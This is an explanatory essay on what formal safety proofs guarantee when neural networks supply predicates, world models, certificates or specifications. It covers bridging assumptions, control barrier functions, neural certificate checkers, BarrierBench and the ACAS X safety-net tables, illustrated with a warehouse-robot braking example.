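# What a formal safety guarantee means when a neural network wrote the specification

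## What does a formal guarantee say, and what does it assume?

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise written description of how it must behave. Computer scientists have produced such proofs for compilers, operating-system kernels and network protocols, and control engineers produce them for vehicles and robots. Unlike a test, which shows what happened on one run, a proof covers every run that the mathematics describes, including those nobody thought to try. In many recent systems, a trained neural network supplies part of what the proof refers to. Its output may determine what counts as a person, serve as the model of how the surroundings change, or even be the written description itself.

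For example, a warehouse robot must not strike a person. It has a camera, and a neural network raises a flag when an image shows a person nearby. The system is the robot with its control program. The formal specification is the precise statement of what the system must do or avoid, in this case that the robot's distance to the nearest person stays above zero while it is moving. The world model is a mathematical description of the surroundings, such as equations for how the robot brakes and how people walk. A verifier is the program or procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification within the world model, and the proof is the chain of reasoning it checks.

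A small proof with invented figures shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the robot drives at no more than 2 metres per second, and its brakes begin to act 0.2 seconds after the flag goes up, then slow it by 2 metres per second every second. At top speed, the robot covers 0.4 metres before the brakes act and another metre while braking, so it stops after 1.4 metres and 1.2 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in that time, so together they close 3.2 metres. If the flag goes up when the person is 3.5 metres away, and stays up, the robot stops with 0.3 metres to spare.

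The proof uses a model in which an inequality replaces the camera and the network. The flag is up exactly when the distance is 3.5 metres or less. In the model, people also approach from farther away across open floor, so nobody steps out from behind a rack two metres ahead. The theorem is about this model, so it remains mathematically true whatever happens in the warehouse.

### From the model to the real system

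*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) defines the gap formally for cyber-physical systems, which are machines in which software controls physical equipment. It begins with four objects. The real system is *w*, and *e* is the set of conditions it meets in operation, such as lighting, weather or human behaviour. The model is *m*, and *x* is whatever the designers used beforehand, such as training data, calibration logs or a pre-trained network.

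An abstract guarantee, written Ĝ, is a property that is true or false of the model and the designers' materials, (*m*, *x*). An operational guarantee, G, is a property that is true or false of the real system in its real conditions, (*w*, *e*), and some observation must be able to refute it. An assumption, A, is a statement about all four at once. One rule connects them:

(*m*, *x* ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (*w*, *e*, *m*, *x* ⊨ A) ⇒ (*w*, *e* ⊨ G)

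The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model satisfies the abstract guarantee, and the assumption holds for this pairing of model and reality, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee.

For the robot, the calculation above establishes Ĝ. The assumption A is that the brakes deliver their rated deceleration on this floor, that people walk no faster than 1.5 metres per second, that they come into range from outside it, and that the flag is up whenever a person is within 3.5 metres. These are all bridging assumptions, because they tie objects in the proof to the real things they stand for. The last one concerns the network's flag, which is a learned predicate, a yes-or-no condition whose value a trained network computes.

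If one of these assumptions is false, the proof no longer gives a reason to think the robot won't hit someone, though the robot may still never do so. A proof that depends on assumptions is therefore a conditional guarantee. End-to-end assurance is stronger. It is a justified claim about harm in the real deployed system, with evidence for every assumption as well as for the proof.

Li and colleagues require an assumption to be both satisfiable and falsifiable. Anyone can prove anything from an assumption that contradicts itself. An assumption that no observation could refute, such as "the environment behaves reasonably", excludes no situation and so gives an engineer nothing to check. Their example of an assumption that meets both requirements is the absence of distribution shift, which means that what the system observes in use follows the same statistical distribution as the data its designers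 trained and calibrated it on. Statistical tests can show this assumption to be false, and when it is false, the confidence figures that a monitor computed from the old data are no longer justified.

The arrow in the rule is also open to doubt. A verifier can check Ĝ because the model is a mathematical object, but the real machine and the warehouse are not, so it can't check that the list of assumptions includes everything needed for the result to carry over to them. The robot's list above leaves out the slope of the floor, and no tool would have reported the omission.

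### Zave and Jackson's account

Requirements engineers, whose job is to establish what a piece of software has to achieve before anyone builds it, arrived at much the same structure in the 1990s. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave it its mature form in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), a paper whose lesson, in Zave's own summary, is that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". Their formula is

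D, S ⊢ R

where ⊢ means that the right-hand side is provable from the left. R is the requirement, a condition that the customer wants to be true in the world. S is the specification of the machine, and it may mention only what happens at the machine's boundary, the signals it reads and the signals it sets. D is domain knowledge: facts about the surroundings that hold with or without the machine. According to *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012), Zave and Jackson regard requirements engineering as complete once someone has found a suitable D and S, after which the rest is largely a technical matter of implementation.

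*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) works through the standard illustration, a landing accident, for students. The requirement was that a pilot can engage reverse thrust if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. Software cannot directly detect that movement, so the designers specified that reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheel sensors give pulses. The requirement follows from this specification by substitution, given two pieces of domain knowledge. The first is that the sensors give pulses if and only if the wheels are turning, and the second is that the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

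Then an aircraft landed on a wet runway and its wheels slid over the water without turning. There were no pulses, so the software blocked reverse thrust, as specified. The derivation was valid, but the premise linking the aircraft's movement to its wheels turning was false. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* identifies the aircraft as an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw and says only that the incident might have resulted from this false premise.

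The robot's argument has the same structure, with the flag in place of the wheel pulses, but an engineer can't examine its weak premise as thoroughly. Van Lamsweerde recommends negating each doubtful assumption and searching for conditions that would make the negation true. In his example, a car releases its handbrake when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that the driver then wants to start moving. An engineer who searches for exceptions finds that the air conditioner also speeds up the motor, most of all on hot days. This works because people know what makes motors speed up and wheels stop turning. Nobody has a comparable theory of what makes a particular network miss a person. An engineer can guess at crouching figures or someone behind a stack of boxes, but has no argument that the list is complete.

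The problem arises at what Zave and Jackson call a designation. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary taken from the 1997 paper, defines this as an informal description of what a basic formal term means in the environment. "Person within 3.5 metres" needs a designation, which a human reader can apply by looking but the robot can't. Engineers therefore draw the machine's boundary after the network and treat the network's flag as if it were a sensor reading. If the network were inside the machine, S would have to define which arrays of camera pixels contain a person, and no one knows how to write that definition. Godfrey and colleagues note in passing that with learned machines S itself becomes informal, whereas previously only D and R were.

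They also list three remedies for when the proof of D, S ⊢ R fails: strengthen the specification S, weaken the requirement R, or strengthen the domain knowledge D. Strengthening the specification requires building a better machine, and weakening the requirement requires telling the customer. Strengthening the domain knowledge takes only one more line stating an assumption, and the proof goes through whether or not the assumption is true. Evidence for the assumption has to come from measurement, which is why Godfrey and colleagues separate proving things about a model from proving that the model is correct.

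Li and colleagues ask when a proved property carries over to the real system. Zave and Jackson also ask whether it was the right property to prove, because their older formula starts from R, what somebody wanted, which Li and colleagues' newer rule leaves implicit.

### What published proofs assume

Li and colleagues read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which means checking and correcting a system while it operates. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and gave each one or more tags, using 14 kinds of tag for assumptions and 9 for guarantees. Because an assumption could have several tags, the percentages below are shares of the 637 assumption tags, not of the 423 assumptions.

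Of the assumptions, 53.8% were about modelling. The largest kind, at 35.5%, concerned the chosen mathematical representation, and another 14.3% concerned whether the model fits the real equipment. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5%. Safety was the most common guarantee, at 27% of the guarantee tags. Yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety than of those supporting feasibility (that a valid plan exists) or performance. One would expect the opposite, because a collision-avoidance proof depends on detecting the obstacle.

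Assumptions about neural components were rarer still. The survey has two tags for them, one for how smoothly or reliably a learned function behaves and one for its architecture, and neither reached 6%. When Li and colleagues tried to write every assumption in symbols, references to a learned module made up 1.7% of the 2,299 language elements they needed. The few neural assumptions mostly described properties fixed in training, such as a bound on how fast the network's output can change with its input. More often, a paper treated the network as one more smooth function in the model. If such a guarantee later fails, a reader can't tell whether anyone examined the network's part in it.

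A better example, which Li and colleagues point to, is a 2021 paper on control with missing measurements. Its safety proof holds only if at most *k* measurements are missing in any window of *m*, which an operator can check by counting. The equivalent for the robot would be a stated limit on how many consecutive frames the network may miss a person. That limit would be much harder to establish, but it would at least have a definite meaning.

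These figures count what authors wrote in their papers. Li and colleagues warn that some assumptions they tagged as "abstraction", a broad category, may have belonged under perception or neural components, that their search probably over-represents modelling and verification work, and that authors may have left out some assumptions because of page limits. The shares also cover the whole corpus, including papers with no network in the loop, so they don't show how often authors who use a network fail to mention it. The survey is good evidence that authors seldom state what their proofs assume about perception, but weaker evidence about what engineers check before deployment.

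### Whether the specification matches the intention

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example of a proof that succeeds for the wrong property. Someone wants a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The verifier will accept the program because it checks the code against the specification and is not given the English request.

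A specification is sound relative to its author's intent if it accepts only behaviours the author intended to allow, and complete if it accepts all of them. Some writers use the two words the other way round. The sorting specification is complete, because every correctly sorted list passes, but it is unsound, because the empty list passes too. A specification that accepts behaviour the requirement forbids, as this one does, is weak. Adding a clause that requires the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times, would fix this.

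A specification can also be too strong, for example if it requires each item to be strictly greater than the last. With the same-items clause in place, that specification is sound but incomplete, because no program can meet it on a list with a repeated number. This error is usually easy to notice, because the proof fails for a correct program. A weak specification causes no such failure. In the part of Amster and colleagues' benchmark written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, all 182 deliberately mismatched pairs of request and specification still pass verification, as the benchmark's design requires.

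Faithfulness is agreement in both directions. A specification that forbids the robot's contact only with people in front of it is weak, because it lets the robot reverse into someone. A robot with a cap over its lens always satisfies the rule "if the flag is up, stop", because its flag never goes up.

### Bugs in verified software

Faulty assumptions can also undermine guarantees for systems that involve no neural network. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers and came with machine-checked proofs. The study found 16 bugs in what the proofs assumed and none in the protocols they proved correct. It lasted more than eight months and included a deliberate search for protocol bugs, of which mature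 unverified systems have many.

That is usually called the trusted computing base: the specification, the verification tools, and the libraries, operating system and hardware beneath the program. Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, the thin code that joins the verified program to the operating system. Verdi's server was written as if one network call would deliver a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part arrived. Chapar's algorithm was designed for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over a protocol that can drop or duplicate packets, so a stale update could overwrite a newer one. In another case, a function from verified code crashed because it ran out of stack memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not model memory use. In the terms used above, these are errors of the world model.

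Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could make the tools accept incorrect programs. The last two bugs were in specifications. One was an assertion in a Chapar test program that repeated the condition under which it ran, so it could never fail. The other was in IronFleet's specification. Users of such a system generally expect it to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers the request twice. IronFleet's code did this, but the specification didn't require it. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew this and that their understanding of the correctness property did not include it, and they added a comment to the source code. The experts who wrote the specification and those who read it thus disagreed about what it should contain.

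Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and the search focused on source code and specifications, so it may have missed bugs elsewhere in the trusted base. A 2026 case involved one of those other parts. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library, together with its proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. One of the main theorems is that, for any data under a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. The size limit is an explicit assumption. Taken alone, the theorem is also weak in the same way as the sorting example, since a program that copies its input without compressing it would satisfy the theorem. The project's other proofs cover the compression format itself.

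*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack by a Claude agent on lean-zip, with the theorems and documentation removed so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It found that a 156-byte file could crash the archive parser, for which nobody had proved anything. The same kind of file could also trigger a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ support code under every Lean program. To reserve space for *n* bytes, the runtime adds 24 and allocates the total. When *n* is the largest number a 64-bit machine can hold, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program then reads far more than 23 bytes into that space. This fault was present in every version of Lean 4 up to that time. No theorem about lean-zip could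 have exposed it, because every such theorem assumes that the runtime is correct.

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes the reasons people nonetheless had to trust older verified systems. Verification took so much work, and mattered so much to a researcher's reputation, that readers assumed no one would spend years proving something trivial. Reviewers read the definitions, and other teams built on the results and found the mistakes. Keles estimates that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold. The proofs need no outside reader, but the definitions, models and provers still do, and the number of careful readers has not grown to match.

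## Which parts of a safety proof can a neural network write without weakening it?

As Keles argued, a proof needs no outside reader because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A computer can take years to find the two prime factors of a very long number, but a single multiplication shows that they are right, whether they came from a theorem or a lucky guess. Likewise, Lean would have rejected a faulty step in the lean-zip proofs no matter how the agents that wrote them had found them.

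A checker is sound if it accepts only things that have the property it checks for. A neural network can propose a proof, a controller or a certificate without anyone having to trust the network, as long as a sound checker checks the proposal. Bad proposals fail the check. The checker may also reject a good proposal or run out of time on it. These failures waste computing time but don't make anything less safe.

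All this holds only if the dynamics (the rules for how the system's state changes over time) and the description of the unsafe states were fixed independently of the network. The checker compares the proposal with both, so if the network influenced either one, its proposal can pass because the network made the problem easier.

### Control barrier functions

A certificate is a mathematical object whose checked properties imply that a system is safe in the model. For robots and vehicles, a common choice is the control barrier function. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, define it for systems of the form

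ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

The state *x* is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and ẋ is its rate of change. The controller chooses the action *u* within the limits of the motors and brakes. The function *f* gives ẋ when the action is zero, and *g* describes how the action changes ẋ.

A control barrier function *h* assigns a number to every state. The states where h(x) ≥ 0 make up the safe set. Two conditions must hold:

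1. The safe set contains no unsafe state, so h(x) < 0 wherever *x* is unsafe.
2. In every state of the safe set, at least one available action *u* satisfies ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left-hand side of the inequality is the rate at which *h* changes under the action *u*. The gradient ∇h lists how fast *h* changes with each component of the state. On the right, α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, and the simplest choice is α(h) = h. Far inside the safe set, *h* is large and can fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall shrinks towards the edge, where *h* is zero and must not fall at all.

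By a 2017 theorem, the safe set is control invariant if both conditions hold. This means that from any state in the set, some choice of actions keeps the system in it forever. The conditions concern only single instants, so a checker can establish this without simulating the system's trajectories.

The same inequality gives a safety filter, a component that changes a proposed action only when the action would leave the certified safe set. Suppose the ordinary controller proposes an action u₀. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

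minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over the available actions *u*, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a quadratic program, because it minimises a squared distance under constraints that are linear in *u*, and computers solve such programs quickly. If u₀ satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the inequality. The second condition guarantees that such an action exists in every state of the safe set. An unverified network can propose u₀, since the filter replaces any action that violates the inequality.

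### The braking robot

Suppose the warehouse robot drives straight towards a person who is standing still, and its brakes act instantly. The state is the distance *d* to the person and the robot's forward speed *v*. The action *u* is the robot's acceleration, which is −a under full braking. The dynamics are ḋ = −v and v̇ = u. A state is unsafe if the robot is moving and *d* is zero or less.

The obvious candidate, h = d, fails the second condition. Its rate of change is −v whatever the robot does, so at d = 0 a moving robot has no action that stops *h* from falling. The function has to allow for the distance the robot needs to stop. A robot that brakes at *a* from speed *v* stops after *v*²/(2*a*), which suggests

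h = d − v²/(2a)

The first condition holds, because *h* is negative whenever the robot is moving and *d* is zero or less. For the second, differentiate:

ḣ = ḋ − (v/a)v̇ = −v − (v/a)u

Under full braking u = −a, so ḣ = −v + v = 0. The gap to the person and the distance needed to stop shrink at the same rate, so *h* stays constant. Since −α(h) is never positive in the safe set, full braking always satisfies the inequality there, so *h* is a valid control barrier function.

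With a = 2 m/s² and v = 2 m/s, the robot needs 4/4 = 1 metre to stop, as calculated earlier. With α(h) = h, the inequality at this speed becomes u ≤ h − 2. At 4 metres from the person, *h* is 3 and the robot may accelerate at up to 1 m/s². At 3 metres it may hold its speed but not increase it. At 1.5 metres the filter makes it brake at 1.5 m/s² or more, and at 1 metre it must brake fully.

The example also shows why someone other than the network has to specify the dynamics. Suppose a network chose *a* as well as *h*, and set *a* to 4 m/s². The derivation would still be valid and the checker would accept it, now with a stopping distance of half a metre. If the real brakes deliver 2 m/s², a robot that begins full braking half a metre away reaches the person at about 1.4 m/s.

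### Training a network to be the barrier function

An engineer can work out *h* by hand for a robot on a straight line. For a robot arm, or a drone among irregular obstacles, there may be no known formula. An older automatic method, sum-of-squares programming, generally needs the dynamics and *h* to be polynomials. Researchers therefore train a network to compute *h*, usually by penalising violations of the conditions at sampled states. But the theorem requires the conditions to hold at every state, and satisfying them at the samples doesn't prove that they hold in between.

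Much of this work concerns barrier certificates, the version for systems with no action to choose, such as those whose dynamics already include the controller. The second condition then requires that the system's motion never take it out of the safe set. Some papers also reverse the sign, making the function positive on the unsafe side.

To prove a particular system safe, the checker must also confirm a third condition, that the safe set contains every state from which the system may start. Without it, a network that outputs −1 everywhere would pass, because its safe set is empty and so contains no unsafe state. The resulting guarantee would be true but would cover no starting state. Even with this check, a network can propose a valid but needlessly small safe set, which reduces performance because the filter brakes earlier than necessary.

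#### Exact checks

The exact methods exploit the structure of ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The pattern of active and inactive units divides the state space into finitely many regions, and within each region the network is a linear function w·x + b with the constant gradient *w*. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, proved that the system can never leave the safe set if and only if w·f(x) ≥ 0 on every piece of the set's boundary. (The result needs some mild conditions on the boundary's shape.)

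Their program finds a first piece by repeatedly halving a line between a point inside the safe set and a point outside it. It then moves to neighbouring pieces across shared faces, which reaches every piece if the boundary is connected. On each piece, an optimiser looks for a point where the inequality fails, and a single such point disproves the certificate. If the optimiser finds none and the system is nonlinear, a solver called dReal tries to prove that none exists. A result of "unsatisfiable" proves this. The only other result means that the inequality fails to within a small numerical tolerance, which leaves the question open.

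The check was needed because seven of the 24 networks that Ren and colleagues examined were not valid certificates. A certificate from an untrusted network also needs a checker without gaps, and Ren and colleagues point out weaknesses in earlier checkers. Some treated the derivative of a ReLU unit as a step function, which is not rigorous at the kinks, where the derivative doesn't exist. Another was reliable only if a numerical optimiser had found the true optimum, which is hard to confirm for nonlinear problems.

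An exact check takes more computation when more regions touch the boundary. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) therefore adds a term to the training objective that reduces the number of these regions.

#### Bounds over whole regions

Linear bound propagation avoids listing the regions. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the leading tool of this kind and use the toy function ReLU(2*x* − 1) + 3. For *x* between 0 and 1, the input to the ReLU lies between −1 and 1, and its output lies between zero and the straight line joining its end points. The whole function therefore lies between 3 and *x* + 3. These bounds are correct but loose. At *x* = 0.5, the upper bound is 3.5, while the function equals 3. If the tool splits the interval at 0.5, the ReLU is inactive on the left half and active on the right, and the bounds on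 both halves become exact.

For a large network, the tool passes such bounds through every layer. If the lower bound on a safety condition is positive throughout a box of states, the condition holds at every state in the box. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the tool splits the box and tries again. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It can check a learned controller and a learned certificate together, because the expression it bounds may combine both networks with the dynamics. It also accepts learned dynamics, but the theorem is then about the learned dynamics.

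Verifying a control barrier function requires bounds on the gradient of *h* as well as on *h* itself, because the second condition contains the gradient. Vertovec and colleagues extended the method to bound the gradient and its product with the dynamics. They replaced nonlinear dynamics with a linear approximation plus a proven limit on its error. They then split the state space wherever the result was undecided. The hardest of their six test systems needed about three million regions. On the two systems where dReal also finished, it took 635 and 1,820 seconds, while the new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on the same networks. Only two of the six systems have a control input, so most of these results concern systems that run by themselves.

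#### Training that ends in a proof

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, combine training and checking. Their training computes guaranteed bounds on the network's output over whole sets, whereas ordinary training measures errors at sample points. The sets are the unsafe states, the starting states, and a collection of shapes that together cover the boundary. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is positive as long as any of these bounds allows a violation. Once it reaches zero, all the conditions hold and the proof is complete.

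Their method succeeded from all ten random starting points on each of 13 systems, but they chose the architecture and settings to suit each system. That choice can matter a great deal, since in a separate comparison the simplest network failed in every run on a system with exponential dynamics. The older tool FOSSIL, which alternates between training a network and checking it, was much slower on the eight-dimensional system (48 seconds against 1) but much faster on the exponential one (0.1 seconds against 19). None of the 13 systems has a control input. The method also has no separate checker, so the user has to trust the code that computes the bounds during training.

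| Work | Method | State dimensions | Hidden units in the network | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Exact check, region by region | 2 to 6 | 16 to 192 | 4 seconds to 8.6 hours |
| Vertovec and colleagues | Linear bounds with splitting | 2 to 4 | 128 to 512 | 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | Set-based training | 2 to 9 | About 10 | 0.5 to 19 seconds on average, training included |

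The times come from different machines and test systems, so we can't use them to rank the methods, but they show how small the problems are. A robot arm with seven joints already has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint.

### Scaling to more dimensions

The number of dimensions often affects verification time more than the size of the network does. The exact method took 13 minutes on a two-dimensional system with 192 hidden units, but 8.6 hours on a six-dimensional one with 24. Splitting also becomes harder as dimensions are added, since dividing each axis into ten gives a hundred boxes in two dimensions and a billion in nine. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which uses bounds and splitting to prove stability, states that the computation required grows rapidly with dimension and that verification can eventually become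 intractable.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) nevertheless certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. It did so by considering only monotone systems, in which increasing any part of the state or the input never lowers any part of the next state. In road traffic, for example, more cars on a road now never means fewer cars later. The unsafe set must also be upper-closed, which means that an unsafe state stays unsafe if any of its components increases, as a jam remains a jam when more cars join it.

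Alavi and colleagues proved that every such system that is safe has a monotone certificate. The checker can then test only the extreme points of a limited number of cells, because the ordering covers everything between those points. Under mild assumptions about how the cells divide the space, the number of simulator runs grows only linearly with the number of dimensions.

The braking robot qualifies if closeness to the person counts as an increase, because starting closer or faster never leaves it farther away or slower. A drone that must avoid a pillar doesn't qualify in its ordinary coordinates, because it can move past the pillar and be safe again. Alavi and colleagues answer the objection about monotonicity by pointing out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. Their method needs only a simulator and the knowledge that the system is monotone, not the equations of motion.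 The simulator and the claim of monotonicity are then part of the world model, and an engineer has to justify them separately.

### Language models as authors of certificates

A certificate can also be an ordinary formula proposed by a language model. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 systems with one to eight dimensions, 68 of which also need a controller. Each problem states the dynamics, the starting states and the unsafe states, so the model does not choose them. The model proposes a formula, and a solver checks it.

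One of their examples is small enough to check by hand. At each step, a state (x₁, x₂) moves to (−0.01x₂, 0.01x₁). The system starts with x₁ between 0.1 and 0.4 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.55. It is unsafe when x₁ is between 0.45 and 0.5 and x₂ is between 0.6 and 1. The certificate is

B(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5

Under BarrierBench's sign convention, *B* must be zero or less at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and it must never increase from one step to the next. Its largest value among the starting states is −0.0375, at (0.4, 0.55), and its smallest among the unsafe states is 0.0625, at (0.45, 0.6). Each step divides x₁² + x₂² by 10,000, so *B* never increases. The system is therefore safe, and the reader can be sure of this without knowing how the model found the formula.

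From a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 problems and GPT-4o solved 17. Taheri and colleagues then built a system around the models that retrieves a similar solved problem, tests each proposal on 5,000 sample states, sends those that pass to a solver and returns any counterexample to the model for another attempt. With this system, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 problems and GPT-4o solved 46. Both models are old as of late 2026, so these figures don't show what current models can do. A low score would mean that fewer systems get a certificate, but it wouldn't cast doubt on the certificates that a sound solver had accepted.

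The solver's soundness needs a closer look, though, because another language-model agent runs the checking stage. It chooses the solver and may replace parts of formulas that are too difficult with Taylor approximations, which are polynomials that resemble the original function near a point. Vertovec and colleagues also use Taylor approximations, but with a proven limit on the error. Without such a limit, the solver's answer applies only to the approximate system. The model has then changed the dynamics after all, and the certificate needs another check against the original equations.

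### A network checked against a complete table

In aviation, one specification is so complete that engineers can check a network against it at every input the network will receive. ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems that advise pilots how to turn, climb or descend. Its designers compute the best advice for each situation in advance and store it in a very large table. A network can store nearly the same information in much less memory, but it will get some entries wrong.

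Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, treat the table as the formal specification, train networks to reproduce it, and run the networks on every entry. Wherever the network disagrees with the table, they store the correct answer in a smaller table. In use, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The combination therefore agrees with the original table everywhere, however many errors the network makes, though more errors make the smaller table larger.

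They built this for two simplified open-source systems, one for horizontal and one for vertical advice. The horizontal system has 40 networks, each covering 53,792 table entries, and the vertical one has nine, each covering 4,053,465. On average, the networks reproduced 99.65% of the horizontal entries and 97.77% of the vertical ones, which leaves roughly 7,500 and 810,000 exceptions to store. The complete systems take up 4.8 and 223 mebibytes, respectively. The full ACAS X table needs at least 4 gibibytes, but it also covers far more situations, so the comparison exaggerates the saving.

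The network in this system is trained on all the data and tested on the same data. This would normally be a serious mistake because it conceals how a network behaves on new inputs, but this system has no new inputs. In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to bound the gap between a network's performance in training and in use. Christensen and colleagues argue that this gap is exactly zero here, though that is their reading of the guidance and not a ruling by the agency.

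The zero applies only to the table's entries. Real situations fall between those entries, and the system rounds each one to the nearest entry. In the horizontal system, 41 values cover the full circle of relative headings, so neighbouring values are on average 9 degrees apart. The exhaustive check does not test whether the rounded advice is good. A 2021 version of the idea proved agreement over whole boxes of situations, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. Christensen and colleagues also fix the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second in the horizontal system. If the original table contains bad advice, the new system will reproduce it.

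### Which roles a checker can clear

The table of advice exists before the network does, and it gives the right answer for every listed input. The warehouse robot's camera has no such table, because there are far too many possible images to list and no definition of a person to apply to them. The same problem arises whenever a network supplies something the checker must take as given. A checker can compare a certificate with the unsafe set, but if a network also defined the unsafe set, the checker has nothing to compare that set with.

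| What the network supplies | What the checker compares it with | Can a checker remove the need to trust the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The unsafe set and the dynamics, either beforehand or through a safety filter during operation | Yes, within the model |
| Proof | The statement of the theorem and the rules of logic | Yes |
| Certificate | The unsafe set, the dynamics and the starting states | Yes, within the model, if the check finishes |
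| Predicate, such as "a person is present" | Nothing formal, because nobody has a definition in terms of pixels | No; people have to measure how often it is wrong |
| World model | Nothing formal, because the comparison is with the physical world | No; people have to test its predictions |
| Specification text | Nothing formal, because the comparison is with what its author meant | No; a checker can find contradictions, but not a wrong meaning |

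## What is guaranteed when a network decides what counts as unsafe?

Engineers let a network define the unsafe states when they can't write the definition themselves, as with the person in the warehouse robot's camera images. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the same difficulty for a car that must slow down at stop signs. A formula over pixels would have to cover every position, shape, angle and colour a stop sign can have. They cite an argument by Sanjit Seshia and Dorsa Sadigh that writing such a formula may be impossible. They add that anyone who had one could use it as the detector and wouldn't need machine learning.

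Some hazards would be hard to define even with better sensors. If a robot knows exactly where it is and where the obstacle is, a collision can be defined as a distance of zero or less between them. Nobody has a comparable formula for a spill, but almost anyone can recognise one in a photograph, so people can label examples and a network can learn a predicate from the labels.

### Two readings of one theorem

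An engineer might summarise the same theorem about the warehouse robot in either of two ways:

- The robot never enters a region that the network labels occupied.
- The robot never strikes a person.

The verifier proves only the sentence about labels. The sentence about people also needs the labels to be right.

Let P mean "a person is within 3.5 metres" and F mean "the flag is up". The verifier proves that if F holds, the robot stops in time. The customer wants the robot to stop in time if P holds. The missing step is the bridging assumption, P ⇒ F.

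The missing step is only that the flag goes up whenever a person is there. If it also goes up for a coat stand, the robot stops unnecessarily, which wastes time but hurts nobody, whereas the proof no longer applies if the flag stays down in front of a person. Which kind of error is dangerous depends on the rule. If a robot arm may let go of a cup only when a network reports a hand underneath, a false detection drops the cup on the floor, while a missed hand only makes someone wait.

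The theorem about labels is still useful because it shows that the controller responds correctly to every flag the network could raise. After an accident, investigators can therefore concentrate on the network and the other bridging assumptions.

### Specifications that contain networks

Xie and colleagues made the theorem about labels into a formal method. They call the network that defines the predicate a specification network, *g*, and they check another network, *f*, against it. For the car, the property is

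if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

where *x* is a camera image, *g* detects stop signs and *f* chooses the driving command.

To check it, their program gives every unit in both networks a variable and writes down the equation that the unit computes. It then negates the property by adding the condition that *g* answers "yes" and *f* does something other than decelerate. A solver searches for values that satisfy the equations and this condition. If none exist, the property holds for every possible image. If the solver finds some, they give a counterexample image.

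The solver treats both networks as sets of equations, so a counterexample shows that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. If both networks fail to detect signs covered in snow, the proof still succeeds. For this reason, Xie and colleagues advise training *g* on different data from *f*, and preferably with a different architecture. The property also holds for every *f* if *g* never outputs "yes", just as the robot with a cap over its lens always satisfies its rule.

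In their experiments, *f* had to give the right class whenever *g* detected that class. For German traffic signs, the solver proved this for every network they trained. For handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time. Xie and colleagues attribute the success with traffic signs to the low resolution of the images, which they had shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels to keep the problem tractable. The specification networks for the signs had only 15 hidden units each. The experiments show that the method works, but not that such a proof is feasible for a real car's camera.

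Most of the images that the solver can construct are random noise, and so were most of the counterexamples that Xie and colleagues found to another property. They therefore added an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its training images. They count an image as realistic if the autoencoder reproduces it closely, and they require the property to hold only for realistic images. The new counterexamples looked like digits. But a learned component now also determines which images the theorem covers, so the theorem doesn't apply to a real camera image that the autoencoder reproduces badly.

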